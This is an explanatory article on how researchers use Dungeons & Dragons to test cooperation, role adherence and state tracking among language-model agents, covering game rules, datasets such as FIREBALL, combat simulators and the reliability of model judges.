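# Tabletop role-playing games as tests of cooperation and social behaviour among language-model agents

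## How a tabletop role-playing game works and why language models are tested in one

In a tabletop role-playing game, players speak and act for invented characters while a referee describes the world, and rules and dice settle uncertain actions. The best known is Dungeons & Dragons, which Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson published in 1974. In the past few years, computer scientists have begun using these games to test language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model usually runs as an agent, which means it repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Researchers look at how a group of agents divide the work, stay in their roles and decide who goes next. The studies are few, and several of the important ones are workshop papers.

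### Who plays and what they do

One participant is the game master (in Dungeons & Dragons, the Dungeon Master), who describes the world, plays everyone outside the players' group and applies the rules. The other players, ideally three to six according to D&D Beyond's *Playing the Game*, the official online rules, each play one character. These characters form the party, a group with a shared goal. The game master runs the monsters but is not the players' opponent, and is responsible for giving them something worth doing and judging the outcome fairly.

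Each player keeps a character sheet, a record of the character's abilities, resources, personality and aims. A character has a score for Strength, Wisdom and four other abilities, and each score converts into a bonus or penalty on die rolls. An average score of 10 adds nothing, and a 16 adds 3. The sheet also records the character's role, and no role includes every skill. A wizard casts spells, a rogue picks locks and a cleric can heal.

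Play repeats a cycle in which the game master describes a scene, the players say what their characters do, and the game master narrates what happens, asking for a die roll when the result is in doubt. The three kinds of play, combat, exploration and conversation with the world's inhabitants, all follow this cycle, but players share the time differently in each. During exploration, one character may search a chest while a second studies a carving and a third keeps watch. They act in no fixed order, and the game master makes sure everyone gets a chance.

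At the start of combat, everyone rolls for initiative, and the results, from highest to lowest, set the order of turns for the whole fight. One pass through the order is a round, which lasts about six seconds in the game world. On a turn, a character can move and take one action, such as attacking or casting a spell. Brief remarks and gestures don't use up the action, but a detailed explanation does, so it is better for a party to make elaborate plans before the fight.

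Hit points measure how much damage a character can take. Losing them has no other effect until they reach 0, when the character usually falls unconscious and begins rolling each turn to stay alive. A character who fails three rolls before succeeding on three dies. Any amount of healing wakes the character, so a companion who gives up a turn to heal can save the character's life and return them to the battle.

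The party also has resources that run out. Spellcasters have a limited number of spell slots, each good for one casting, and higher-level slots allow stronger spells. A short rest of about an hour restores some resources but not others. *DungeonBench* (Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay, 2026), a test of tactical reasoning in Dungeons & Dragons combat, gives an example in which a party of four must get through a day of linked fights with one short rest. After a fight in the North Nave, Cassian has 19 of 33 hit points and Nix has 30 of 38. The party rests, and both return to full health. The fight in the Lower Yard then leaves Cassian at 8, with no rest left. Resting early was a decision for the whole party, even though Nix hardly needed it, and it may have been right or wrong depending on what lay ahead.

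### Cooperation in numbers

Suppose the party is searching a room for a hidden compartment, and the game master sets the difficulty at 15, which is medium under the rules. The character best at searching has a bonus of +5, with 3 from a Wisdom score of 16 and 2 from training in perception. The player rolls a twenty-sided die and adds the bonus, so a roll of 10 or more succeeds. The chance of success is 11 in 20, or 55%.

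A companion with no bonus could also search, and would need to roll a 15 or more, a 30% chance. Both searches fail 0.45 × 0.70 = 31.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of them finds the compartment is 68.5%.

The companion could instead help the better searcher. Under the 2014 edition of the rules, set out in D&D Beyond's *Using Ability Scores*, the character leading the effort then rolls twice and keeps the better die, which is called advantage. The search fails only if both of the better searcher's rolls fail, which happens 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, so the chance of success is about 80%. In combat, the companion has to use the Help action to do this, which means giving up an attack or a spell.

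It matters who helps whom, because if the untrained companion leads and the expert assists, the chance of success is 1 − 0.70², or 51%, which is lower than the expert's chance alone. The helper must also be able to attempt the task unaided, so a character who has never learned to use thieves' tools can't help a companion pick a lock. To cooperate well, players need to know what is on each other's character sheets, and one of them has to give up a roll.

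Helping raises the chance of success from 68.5% to 80%, a large gain for the players but one that is hard to detect because the dice add so much chance variation. An experimenter who counted only successes would need roughly 230 attempts from each pair to tell a pair that always helps from one that never does (at a 5% significance level and 80% statistical power). With only a few dozen games, the agents' choices are much better evidence of cooperation than their success rate.

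### Four behaviours

Party members coordinate when they fit their actions together to serve their shared goal. They might help the better searcher, attack the same monster, or save a spell because a companion will need it two rooms later. Coordination shows in the choices they make, and a well-coordinated party can still lose because of bad dice rolls.

Role adherence is how far an agent speaks and acts as its assigned character would, within that character's knowledge and abilities. These limits are easier to overlook than the character's voice. A character should not know what only the game master has read, or cast a spell that is not on the character sheet. Human players move in and out of character all the time. *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) gives two forum posts about a single bowshot. In the first,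 an archer named Kuros draws the string, takes a breath to steady himself and shoots. The second notes what the rules allow in a surprise round, the attack roll and 10 points of damage. An agent could describe the shot well in character and still get the rules or numbers wrong.

In combat, the initiative order determines who speaks or acts and when, so researchers can learn almost nothing from combat about whether agents can manage turn-taking themselves. Outside combat, agents have to notice when a question is meant for someone else, when a quiet player has something to add, and when to stop talking.

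Group social dynamics are the patterns that form among the members: who leads, whose suggestions the others follow, how disagreements end, and whether the group turns against a member or helps one who falls behind. These patterns appear only over several exchanges.

These behaviours can conflict. If a character sheet describes a reckless warrior, an agent that charges ahead of the party is playing its role well but ruining the party's plan. If a researcher scores only role-playing or only cooperation, whether the move counts as a success depends on which one they chose. Agents also need to track the state of the game, which means keeping a correct account of positions, health, resources and past events. A healer that has lost count of a companion's hit points will look just like one that does not cooperate.

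### Why researchers chose these games

Callison-Burch and colleagues, who built a dataset of nearly 900 forum games, trace the idea to 2017, before ChatGPT, when Ellis and Hendler proposed open-ended creative games as the next challenge for artificial intelligence after chess and Go. Dungeons & Dragons has none of the features that chess and Go share: two players who take alternate turns, gains for one that are losses for the other, no element of chance, and a board that both players can see in full.

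The party is probably the most useful feature of the game for studying cooperation, because its members want the same outcome but differ in what they can do to reach it. If every character could do the same things, a group of agents might get by with each one playing well alone. Because characters are divided into classes with different abilities, agents that play this way put the party at a disadvantage.

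Play also happens in language. Several players say what their characters do, and in the same conversation they joke, plan, bargain and ask about the rules. Much of what they say depends on something said long before. Each player knows different things about the game world. In *CALYPSO*, a study of language models as assistants to game masters, Zhu, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that each player has to build a personal understanding of the world while keeping track of what the other players and their characters know. Any team whose members have seen different things must do something similar.

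What an agent says has consequences because the rules are binding. An agent may announce that its character leaps across a chasm, but the character falls if the distance is too great. Many of the experiments enforce the rules with a rules engine, software that tracks the state of the game, checks whether actions are legal and computes their results. Researchers can then compare what an agent declared with what its character could do. This comparison is useful because, as Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Setting the DC*, an agent can narrate in the right style without playing well.

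The length of the games is another reason to test models in them. Zhu and colleagues describe games that run over many sessions, often for months or years. Most tests of language models are short, but companies increasingly deploy the models to work for long stretches with little supervision. *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, UC San Diego's account of the work by Zeng and colleagues, gives this gap as a main motive. So far, their simulator covers only single fights, and they list full campaigns among their next steps.

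Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara had a practical rather than scientific motive in *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*. They wanted agents to stand in for players who can't make it to a session, because clashing schedules stall or end many games.

There are also reasons to doubt that the game is a good test. It has no official score, and players often do things because they are fun or in character. Researchers who want a clean measure therefore tend to focus on combat, where they can count wins and hit points but where there is the least conversation. Using software to apply the rules narrows the test further. Ismayilov and colleagues left out illusion spells whose value depends on what a creature believes, because software cannot settle that without inventing a ruling. Human players would talk it over.

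Models' familiarity with the game is another problem. Zhu and colleagues assumed that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had already absorbed enough of the game and its books in training to have the background a game master needs. This spares the experimenter a long explanation of the rules, but a model may also have read the adventure it is playing. The San Diego fights come from the published adventure *Lost Mine of Phandelver*, according to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*, so a clever opening move there could come from the model's training data.

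### One agent per character, or one model for the party

Whether a study can show anything about cooperation depends above all on how the characters are controlled. Each party member may have its own agent, with its own prompt and memory, or one model may choose the actions of the whole party. The transcript of a fight can look much the same either way.

*DungeonBench* uses central control, meaning that one controller chooses the moves of several characters. In a fight called Moonhook Eyrie, an air elemental hurls members of the party about, and the ranger Vael casts a spell to slow Aurel's fall. A round later a manticore hits Vael three times, and Aurel spends a powerful spell slot on healing that restores 30 hit points. Although the moves look like two comrades helping each other, the same controller chose both, so Aurel did not have to notice that Vael was in trouble or be asked for help.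 The fight tests planning, specifically whether the controller can weigh a healing spell now against using the same slot later. Ismayilov and colleagues intended this, and they show the controller the full state of the battle so that they can attribute its mistakes to tactics rather than to poor perception or memory.

The clearest example of separate control is a prompt from a computer game rather than a tabletop one. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) places several agents in a game world with roles such as warrior, forager and miner. Each agent receives its own observation. In the example prompt, the forager sees a tree three steps to the north, the warrior one step to the west and the miner close by, along with the health of both teammates. The agent can message its teammates and is instructed to be specific, for example by saying that it needs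 two pieces of wood. It can also keep up to 1,000 characters of private notes, which the prompt describes as its only memory from one turn to the next. If an agent learns something useful and does not share it, its teammates go without that information. If two agents form different plans, they have to discover the difference and agree on one plan.

In the hidden compartment example, a central controller compares the two characters' bonuses and assigns the roll to the better searcher. With separate agents, the companion has to know or ask who searches best, offer to help and give up its own attempt, and the searcher has to accept the offer. Any of these steps can fail, and each failure leaves a record that researchers can read.

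One model can play every role, as long as no agent has access to another's prompt and memory. People can also take some of the roles. Live Science describes a game in which a model serves as game master while two models and two humans play the heroes. Even when agents are controlled separately, they may not talk much. If they all run on the same model and see the same complete map, they may arrive at the same plan without communicating, and their success is then little evidence of how they would manage when one of them knows something the others do not.

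## What records of human games can test

The first studies tested language models on records of games that people had already played, rather than having agents play together. Researchers hid part of each record from a model and scored how well the model filled it in. These records were plentiful because many groups play in writing, with each player posting moves on a forum or in a chat channel.

Louis and Sutton (2018), in *Deep Dungeons and Dragons*, collected 1,544 role-playing games of various genres from one such forum. Players there describe their characters before the game starts, so Louis and Sutton could test whether these descriptions make the characters' actions easier to predict. Adding the acting character's description helped a little, lowering their model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for each next word) from 105 to 97 on games it had not seen.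 To get a clean signal, they kept only the sentences in each post that began with the acting character's name. In their sample post, Ana Blackclaw notices that another woman is in trouble on a slope, slides down and pulls her back. The filter would discard this rescue because none of those sentences begins with Ana's name.

The dataset in *Storytelling with Dialogue* (Rameshkumar and Bailey, 2020) preserves much more of the group's interaction. It contains transcripts of 159 episodes of *Critical Role*, a live-streamed show in which the same people play Dungeons & Dragons week after week. The game master speaks 28% of the 398,682 turns. But Rameshkumar and Bailey wanted models that could summarize an episode, and they did not score how the players worked together.

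### The forum dataset of 2022

Callison-Burch and colleagues gathered 896 games from D&D Beyond's forum, with 815,106 turns and 532,270 dice rolls. The average game had eight players and 910 turns. In one of their two tasks, a model reads seven turns and writes the eighth. In the other, it works out the state of the game at a given turn, such as whether the party is in combat, or a character's class and current action.

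The forum has no record of the game state, so the researchers inferred it with rules of thumb. They assumed that whoever posted first was the game master, and that a player who mentioned wizards more than any other class was probably playing a wizard. Where the rules gave no answer, a small neural network predicted the missing information from the post alone. According to Callison-Burch and colleagues, this network was right about combat 91% of the time but did slightly worse than chance on a character's race.

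The writing task used five versions of LaMDA, Google's 64-billion-parameter conversational model. One version had no special training. The other four were trained further (fine-tuned) on the forum games, and three of these also received state labels for the earlier turns, the current turn or both. Six professional raters, five of whom had played role-playing games, then judged 500 outputs.

Untrained LaMDA made sense 81% of the time, and the version fine-tuned on forum text alone made sense 90% of the time. With state labels the figure was 86% to 88%, and for the turns that people had actually written it was 92%. So fine-tuning brought the model close to the human line, and the state labels added nothing that the raters could see. (With perhaps 100 outputs per model, a gap of four points is within the noise.)

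The labels did help on one automatic measure, the share of words or word pieces that the model predicted correctly. This share was 46.9% with no labels, 46.8% with labels for earlier turns, and 49.7% with labels for the current turn. But the labels for the current turn include the action the character is about to take, which gives away a good part of the answer.

They were more useful for assigning a role. In one example, goblins ambush three characters escorting a wagon, and the same model continues the scene as each character in turn. It casts a spell as Taako, a wizard, and shouts the name of a dwarf god as Merle, a dwarf cleric. Both replies include attack rolls, a 22 and a 27, that the model made up. As Magnus, a fighter, it goes to help Merle and Taako get the wagon moving, then loses sight of them in the forest and decides to find them. The offer of help sounds cooperative, but a human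 playing Merle would probably have pointed out that Merle was standing by the wagon.

The results for state tracking were worse. The fine-tuned model filled in 82% of the labels correctly, but always guessing the most common value would have scored 73%. The model did worse than that guess on whether the party was in combat (82% against 89%), and it got all of a turn's labels right only 58% of the time. It also had the correct labels for all earlier turns, so its mistakes could not accumulate as they would over a long game. Callison-Burch and colleagues' raters only read outputs, and the team wrote that any claim about how well AI plays alongside people would require an interactive study.

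### Training a game master to anticipate the player

A game master who mentions a rustling in the bushes usually wants somebody to go and look. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, tried to bring that effect on the listener into the training. They used the same forum games, and the method had four parts:

1. Annotators labelled about 2,500 examples, marking the sentence in the game master's post that guided the player. A model trained on their work labelled the rest.
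2. GPT-3 inferred what the game master had wanted, given the post and what the player did next.
3. A second model, the player model, learned to predict which of 23 kinds of ability check (a die roll for something like perception or persuasion) the player would make in response.
4. The game-master model wrote some guidance, the player model predicted the response, and the game-master model earned a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the intention and 0 if it did not.

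The trained game master produced roughly three times as many replies that were fluent, fitted the story and led to the intended action as a model with neither intentions nor a simulated player, though fluency on its own fell. Of the studies of records, this comes closest to judging a model by the effect of its words, but the simulated player only predicts that effect. Its predictions matched the real player's next check 71% of the time. People given the same task managed only 76%, probably because players also act on long-term plans and habits that the transcript doesn't show.

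Another weakness of the reward is that a blunt instruction earns as much as a good hint. In one sample, the game master intends for Kif, a druid, to sense whether anyone is inside some houses. One version of the trained model tells Kif that he can sense whether anyone is inside, then copies the rest of the intention almost word for word. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish direct from subtle guidance.

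They also reduced each game to an exchange between the game master and one player. In the transcript they use to explain the game, Clint responds to movement in the bushes with a perception check, and Vi says she'll help and rolls too. A training example built around Clint stops at his roll, so it omits Vi's help, which is the only cooperation between players in the passage.

### Recording the true state

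Guessing the state from forum posts was clearly a handicap, so several of the same researchers went to a source that had it. Avrae is a rules engine for games on the chat service Discord. Players write what their characters do and then type a command to make it happen. Zhu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *FIREBALL*, worked with Avrae's developer to record nearly 25,000 fights, with 8 million messages, 2.1 million commands and the state of the game before and after each action. (Zhu also led *CALYPSO*, the study of assistants for game masters.)

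Their first task was to turn a player's words into the right command. When Filgo the dwarf swings his axe at "the wolf", the command has to attack DW1, which is Avrae's label for that wolf. They fine-tuned the December 2022 version of GPT-3 on 30,000 examples. With the game state in the prompt, 73% of its commands ran successfully, compared with 24% without it. On ten scenarios that checked whether the command also did what the player meant, the scores were 65% with the game state and 23% without it.

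The state mattered a lot here but little to the forum model. This is partly because the forum labels were rough, but the bigger reason is probably the task. A plausible sentence can call a combatant "the wolf", but a command needs its label, which a model can't know without seeing the list of combatants.

The model also made some use of the character sheet. When the researchers deleted Fireball from a cleric's spell list, the model switched to Burning Hands. It was worse at using information about the rest of the party. When asked to target "the casters", it failed to pick out the party's spellcasters, even though the prompt listed everyone's class. These were informal checks on two scenarios.

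In the second task, the model narrated the result of an action, and 45 experienced Avrae users rated the narrations. When the model saw only the recent chat, its narrations made sense 36% of the time. Adding the result of the action raised this to 52%. Adding the full list of combatants and their condition raised it to 55%, but that increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The lines people had written in the actual games scored 54%.

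An example helps explain that last figure. Umbrage, a bard, plays his pipes to frighten seven monstrous dogs, and three take fright. The player's actual next line returns Umbrage to the melee and doesn't mention the spell. The player presumably had reasons, but a rater who sees only a few messages can't know them. One of the models wrote that the first dog had fallen, when it still had all 39 of its hit points. Zhu and colleagues trace this common error to the players, who tend to narrate kills and skip ordinary hits, so a model trained on their prose is likely to write a kill.

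The raters complained most often that the models took over other people's characters, deciding how they moved or what they said. This is a serious breach of manners at a real table, and it is hard to train away using the written record because every line in it records what some player said or did.

The recordings contain much cooperation that these tasks leave out. When matching prose to commands, the researchers kept only lines by the acting player and the game master, and they removed talk outside the story from the lines that followed a command. One of their examples of such talk is a player asking how much health another has left, a question a good healer would ask. The full recordings keep these messages and could serve as a baseline for how human groups behave. They don't include map positions or characters' inventories, so they often can't show whether a healer could have reached the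 companion who needed help.

### Choosing an action in 2025

*Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) used the FIREBALL records again to test newer models on a harder task. The model read the state of the fight and the recent dialogue, decided what the current player should do and wrote the command. The researchers tested two 8-billion-parameter models derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 and fine-tuned neither. One was an ordinary model trained to follow instructions, and the other, a DeepSeek model, had further training to reason at length before answering.

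They ran both on 4,071 situations with five versions of the prompt. At least 98% of the commands had the right format. The more informative score, the Reference Check, measures whether the character has the chosen attack or spell and whether the target is in the fight.

| Prompt | Instruction model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format and one example for attacks; "reason step by step" | 55% | 45% |
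| 2. Formats and examples for attacks and spells; choose from what the character has; ignore the examples' content; "reason step by step" | 87% | 72% |
| 3. As prompt 2, without "reason step by step" | 92% | 74% |
| 4. As prompt 2, without the examples | 87% | 74% |
| 5. Format for attacks only, no example; "reason step by step" | 62% | 48% |

The instruction model did better every time and took about a third as long to run. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Explaining how to cast a spell and telling the model to use what the character has coincided with gains of more than 25 points for both models. Deleting the single sentence about step-by-step reasoning gave the instruction model another five points, and the test covered enough situations that this gain is not chance. However, the first author revised the prompts after reading outputs from the same situations,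 so the 92% figure may be slightly too high. One pair of small models also can't settle whether reasoning helps, because the two differ in other ways and both are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

A prompt can steer a model's choice, as happened with Cressida Caldwell, a witch with a long list of spells and 8 of her 38 hit points left. The first prompt's only example was an attack with a longbow. The DeepSeek model's reasoning cited that example as a possible reason for Cressida to attack, and the model then had her attack with a dagger. An experimenter who saw only the move might have attributed it to recklessness or poor teamwork.

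### A turn with no consequences

On the same turn, Cressida's real player cast Dissonant Whispers, a spell that hurts an enemy and drives it off. The instruction model proposed casting Healing Word on Inquisitus, presumably a companion, so both its spell and its target were wrong when measured against the record. It also got the command's keyword wrong.

Healing Inquisitus could still have been the better move. If Inquisitus was unconscious, the spell would have put another fighter back on their feet. But Cressida was weak herself, so it could also have been foolish. The record doesn't show which, because it continues from the spell she did cast. We don't see whether Inquisitus would have got up, whether a monster would have taken advantage of Cressida's weakness, or whether a companion would have asked why she didn't heal herself. The model is then given an unrelated situation.

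Researchers know that matching the human move is a poor test. Zhou and colleagues found no significant link between a reply's overlap with the original wording and how fluent people judged it. Delafuente and colleagues expected low overlap, since a player usually has many valid moves, and scores were close to zero on one standard measure. They used the Reference Check to avoid this problem. It would accept the healing spell's target, but it also accepts any other target in the fight, so a model that attacks its own companion passes as long as the weapon is on the character sheet.

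To find out whether healing Inquisitus was worth a turn, someone has to continue the fight from that point, with another player deciding what Inquisitus does next.

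## Combat simulations in which a separate agent plays each character

Zeng, Li and colleagues presented *Setting the DC* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025. (DC stands for difficulty class, the number a die roll has to reach.) The paper describes a combat simulator called D&D Agents, in which language models play every role. One agent is the game master and runs the monsters. Four others play one hero each and can send each other messages.

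Agents in this simulator can also fail in more ways than those in earlier combat work. In *Reinforcement Learning Environment with LLM-Controlled Adversary in D&D 5th Edition Combat* (2025), a language model controlled only the enemy, and the heroes were small agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The model received a map drawn in text characters, a short description of both sides and a list of available actions to pick from. An agent in D&D Agents has to make a tool call, a structured request to the rules engine, and fill in details such as who is attacking whom, so it can request an impossible action.

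### A monster's turn and a player's turn

To wound a hero, the game master's agent has to go through the engine. ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice* gives the order of the steps, and a goblin with a bow can serve as an illustration (the numbers are invented):

1. The agent reads the state. It asks the engine where everyone is, how many hit points they have and what conditions affect them, and it picks the party's cleric as the target.
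2. It moves the goblin, if the goblin needs a better position.
3. It checks line of sight. If a ridge stands between the goblin and the cleric, the goblin can't shoot.
4. It requests the attack. The engine confirms that the goblin still has an action left and rolls a twenty-sided die. The goblin has a bonus of 4 and the cleric's armour sets the target at 16, so the arrow hits on a 12 or more, a 45% chance.
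5. It applies the damage, allowing for any resistance the cleric has.
6. It goes through the temporary conditions, so that a spell that has run out stops affecting the goblin.
7. It resets whatever comes back each turn, such as movement, and writes a marker that ends the turn.

A player's turn starts the same way. For example, the wizard's agent reads the game state and sees two goblins standing close together. It checks that a spell would reach them and that it has a spell slot left, then proposes the spell to the game master. The game master's agent makes the tool call, and the engine rolls the dice and updates the hit points. The wizard's agent then sends its teammates a tactical message, such as a warning that the archer on the ridge is still fighting.

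Player agents only propose actions, which the game master's agent then carries out, so each hero's move depends on two agents. If a spell hits the wrong goblin, the wizard's agent may have named the wrong target, or the game master's agent may have garbled the request. Readers can usually tell which happened from the log of tool calls, but not from a count of wins.

The heroes openly coordinate only through messages, and they have less to tell each other than players at a real table do. The tools let a model look up how much health a monster has left, which human players normally have to guess from the game master's description. Agents therefore need messages mainly to learn their teammates' intentions, such as which goblin they mean to attack or whether they are about to fill the doorway with fire. This makes the simulator a fairly easy test of communication.

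### The fights

Zeng and colleagues ran 27 scenarios built from three fights in a published adventure, which UC San Diego lists as Goblin Ambush, Kennel in Cragmaw Hideout and Klarg's Cave. According to Live Science, each scenario combined one of these fights with a set of four characters and a power level (low, medium or high). Three fights at three power levels make nine combinations, which suggests that there were three different parties. Wargamer's *Scientists made AIs play D&D with each other* reports that every character class took part. That would fit, since three parties of four could include each of the twelve classes in the basic rules once.

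The 27 scenarios are variations on three early fights from the same adventure, so a model that is good at fighting goblins in a cave will do well in many of them. The maps, which were generated by a program, add some variety through differences in height and obstacles that block shots.

Each episode lasted ten turns, Live Science reports. A turn here probably means a full round, in which case each hero acts ten times and an episode covers about a minute of game time. If it means one creature's turn, ten turns would cover the initiative order only once or twice. Either way, the test is short for a study of long-running agents, although a single turn can involve half a dozen tool calls.

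The researchers fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine the dice rolls, so that every model started from identical conditions. This removes some luck from the comparison but probably not all of it. Unless each creature has its own sequence of rolls, the luck is matched only until two models make different decisions. For example, if the next roll is a 20, the paladin gets it by attacking in one model's game, but it goes to a goblin if another model has the paladin run for cover.

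### What the six scores measure

The researchers scored the transcripts and the record of tool calls on six measures, and these scores, rather than wins and losses, were the main result. Some of the measures are much more relevant to cooperation than others.

| Score | What it measures | Bearing on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Function Usage | Whether the agent calls the right tools | None; this is one agent's tool use |
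| Parameter Fidelity | Whether the details in a call are correct, such as the target | None; this is one agent's tool use |
| Function Efficiency | Whether the agent avoids redundant queries | None; this is one agent's tool use |
| State Tracking | Whether the agent keeps a correct account of health, positions and conditions | Necessary for helping anyone, but not itself help |
| Tactical Optimality | Whether the agent makes sensible choices in combat | Indirect; good teamwork should raise it, but so should good solo play |
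| Acting Quality | Whether characters stay in role, and how many distinct voices the model keeps up | Measures role adherence |

Tactical Optimality comes closest to measuring teamwork. But the examples in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points* (Petrova, 2026) are attacking when an enemy is in range and moving to safety when injured, and a lone adventurer should do both. Retreating can even be bad teamwork if the injured fighter was the only one protecting the wizard from the goblins.

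None of the six scores measures the messages agents send each other. An agent could send its teammates nothing useful for a whole fight, or ignore everything they sent, and lose points only if its own choices suffered. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in an online fantasy game, measures teamwork more directly by tracing which actions depended on which others and calculating the fraction of the team's effort that contributed to the outcome. A similar measure should be possible in D&D Agents, because the engine already records every action and its result.

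The simulator would also allow a simpler experiment, running the same fights with and without messages between the heroes to see whether their choices change. If a hero who receives "take the archer first" attacks the archer no more often than one who receives nothing, the message has no effect on the choice of target. If the heroes concentrate their attacks just as well without messages, they are coordinating because they share a view of the battlefield or because they run on the same model.

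### Results by model

The three models all date from 2024 and were about two generations old by late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, led on most scores and used the tools most reliably. OpenAI's GPT-4o came close behind, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored well below both. UC San Diego and Live Science call the OpenAI model GPT-4, but the paper calls it GPT-4o, as quoted in *Scientists Forced AI Language Models To Play Dungeons & Dragons* (Felton, 2026).

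The researchers also tried an open model with 120 billion parameters. It couldn't keep track of which character it was playing and never produced a valid episode. It failed at the most basic kind of role adherence, before tactics mattered. If an agent loses track of its character, its teammates can't rely on anything it promises to do.

In the easier fights, all three models kept most of their heroes alive and used similar amounts of their resources. They differed in the harder fights, where Claude 3.5 Haiku used its spells and special abilities freely and won sooner. The design rewarded this spending, though ScienceBlog presents it as a successful taste for risk. Each fight stood alone, so the more cautious models gained nothing from the spell slots they saved.

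The number of surviving heroes may also understate how well a model plays them if the same model plays the monsters, because better tactics help both sides. The researchers compared models on their goblins' taunts as well as their heroes' speeches, which suggests that a single model played every character in many of the fights, though UC San Diego says the models also played against each other. The six scores are less affected by this problem because they measure the quality of the choices themselves.

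The ranking will probably soon be out of date. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* has current models run adventures on a rules engine, and its main score is the share of runs that a model finishes cleanly and rulings that it gets right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 84 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 69, the reverse of the order in 2025. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because running a game and playing a hero are different tasks. But it suggests that a predecessor's success against Klarg isn't a good reason to choose a current model for a party.

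### Losing track of the fight

Agents sometimes failed even when they had the right information. ScienceBlog describes models that checked whether an attack was valid, were told it wasn't, and attempted it anyway. Geek Native's *Scientists force AI to play Dungeons & Dragons* describes a model that looked up an enemy's hit points, got a result of 0, and attacked the corpse. Models also ignored conditions affecting their own characters.

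Attacking a corpse can be a small failure of teamwork as well as a lapse by one agent. In a party of four, others cause most of what changes between an agent's turns. For example, the ranger may kill the goblin that another agent was planning to attack. If that agent doesn't change its plan, the party wastes a quarter of its actions for that round.

ScienceBlog reports state errors in about 1% of actions for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 4.3% for DeepSeek-V3. If each episode ran for ten rounds, the four heroes alone took up to 40 turns, so a fight involved roughly 50 actions. If each action carried the same independent risk of error, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 actions without an error, and DeepSeek-V3 would have about an 11% chance (0.957⁵⁰).

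However, the errors are not independent, and they became more common as the fights went on. Suppose DeepSeek-V3's error rate rose steadily from zero to 8.6% over the 50 actions, keeping the average at 4.3%. The chance of a perfect fight would hardly change, but the first ten actions would be free of errors about 92% of the time and the last ten only about 45%. If the rate kept rising, a fight twice as long would have much more than twice as many errors. The average error rate in short fights is therefore a poor predictor of the rate over a whole campaign.

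Errors probably also come in runs, because an agent that wrongly believes a goblin is alive may act on that belief more than once. This makes error-free fights more likely than the simple calculation suggests. If every false belief led to three errors, DeepSeek-V3 would form a new one on only about 1.4% of its actions, and nearly half of all 50-action fights would contain none. The errors would be concentrated in the remaining fights. This matters for a study of cooperation because a teammate cannot prevent an isolated error, but it can notice a companion attacking the same corpse twice and tell it to stop. The frequency of such corrections would be more informative about the party than the error rate is.

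The reason the errors build up is less clear. The record that the agent has to read gets longer, and it comes to include the agent's own earlier mistakes, which the agent may treat as facts. Newer models that reason at length before acting are less prone to treating their mistakes as facts, but their errors still build up. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* tested how well models keep a story consistent, and its best model, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of only 42% after 20 turns. Zeng and colleagues wrote of the three models they tested that "All LLMs exhibit progressive degradation in long-horizon scenarios".

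### Speeches in the line of fire

The press praised the models' acting. Goblins shrieked "shiny man's gonna bleed" during fights, warlocks became dramatic for no particular reason, and paladins made heroic speeches while stepping into the line of fire. Geek Native concluded that the models often put drama ahead of survival.

That may be right, but the examples don't establish it. The rules don't penalise a short speech. The danger comes from stepping into the open, and a model with a weak grasp of tactics might have done that in silence. Stepping out isn't always a mistake, either. A paladin usually wears heavy armour and can survive more damage than a wizard, so walking in front to draw the arrows is a reasonable way to protect the party. To tell heroism from carelessness, a researcher would need to know whether anyone behind the paladin was in danger. The researchers say they don't know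 why the behaviour appeared, but they could test whether the speeches cause the blunders by rerunning the fights with agents that act without narrating.

The scoring may have made the acting look better than it was. Petrova explains that the Acting Quality score used "persona density", which is roughly how much of the speech sounds like the character, and "trait diversity", which is roughly how many different kinds of character the model can play. A stirring speech should raise persona density even at a terrible moment, because a separate score, Tactical Optimality, covers timing. An agent that gives up its position to deliver a good line can therefore gain on one score what it loses on the other.

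The models differed more in style than in how readily they played their characters. DeepSeek-V3 wrote short lines such as "I dart left" and reused the same few voices. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its vocabulary with the character, making the bard witty and the druid calm. GPT-4o mixed vivid stage directions with talk about tactics, so its persona density was middling. A party needs to discuss tactics in a fight, so a score for staying in character may well penalise useful teamwork, such as an agent breaking character to warn the cleric about an archer.

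Semafor's *Dungeons & Dragons puts top AI models to the test* (2026) describes two of Claude's personas, "Pack Hunter" and "Brutish Enforcer", as player styles. They would suit the kennel wolves and the bugbear Klarg better than they would suit most heroes. If the personas came from the wolves and Klarg, the game master's agent produced some of the variety, and a high acting score is weaker evidence about how well the party members kept to their own roles.

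### How far to trust the model judges

Reading every transcript by hand would take a long time, so the researchers used language models as judges to score the transcripts and compared some of the scores with people's ratings. ScienceBlog gives the Pearson correlations as about 0.96 to 0.98, which is very high, since 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. Petrova takes them to mean that the framework could test many more models without a human watching every game.

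A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be consistently wrong. If the judge gave every transcript two points more than a person would, the correlation would be perfect. Such an error does little harm to a ranking, but it matters when deciding whether a model's tactics are good enough.

The more serious worry is that a high correlation with human ratings may reflect only large differences between models. Suppose three models' games average 4, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale, with individual games varying around those averages by about 0.4 points. If the judge and the human raters agree on the averages, but their scores for games by the same model are unrelated, the overall correlation is still about 0.97. This judge could identify the model that plays worse than the others, but it would be useless for deciding which of two games by the same model was better.

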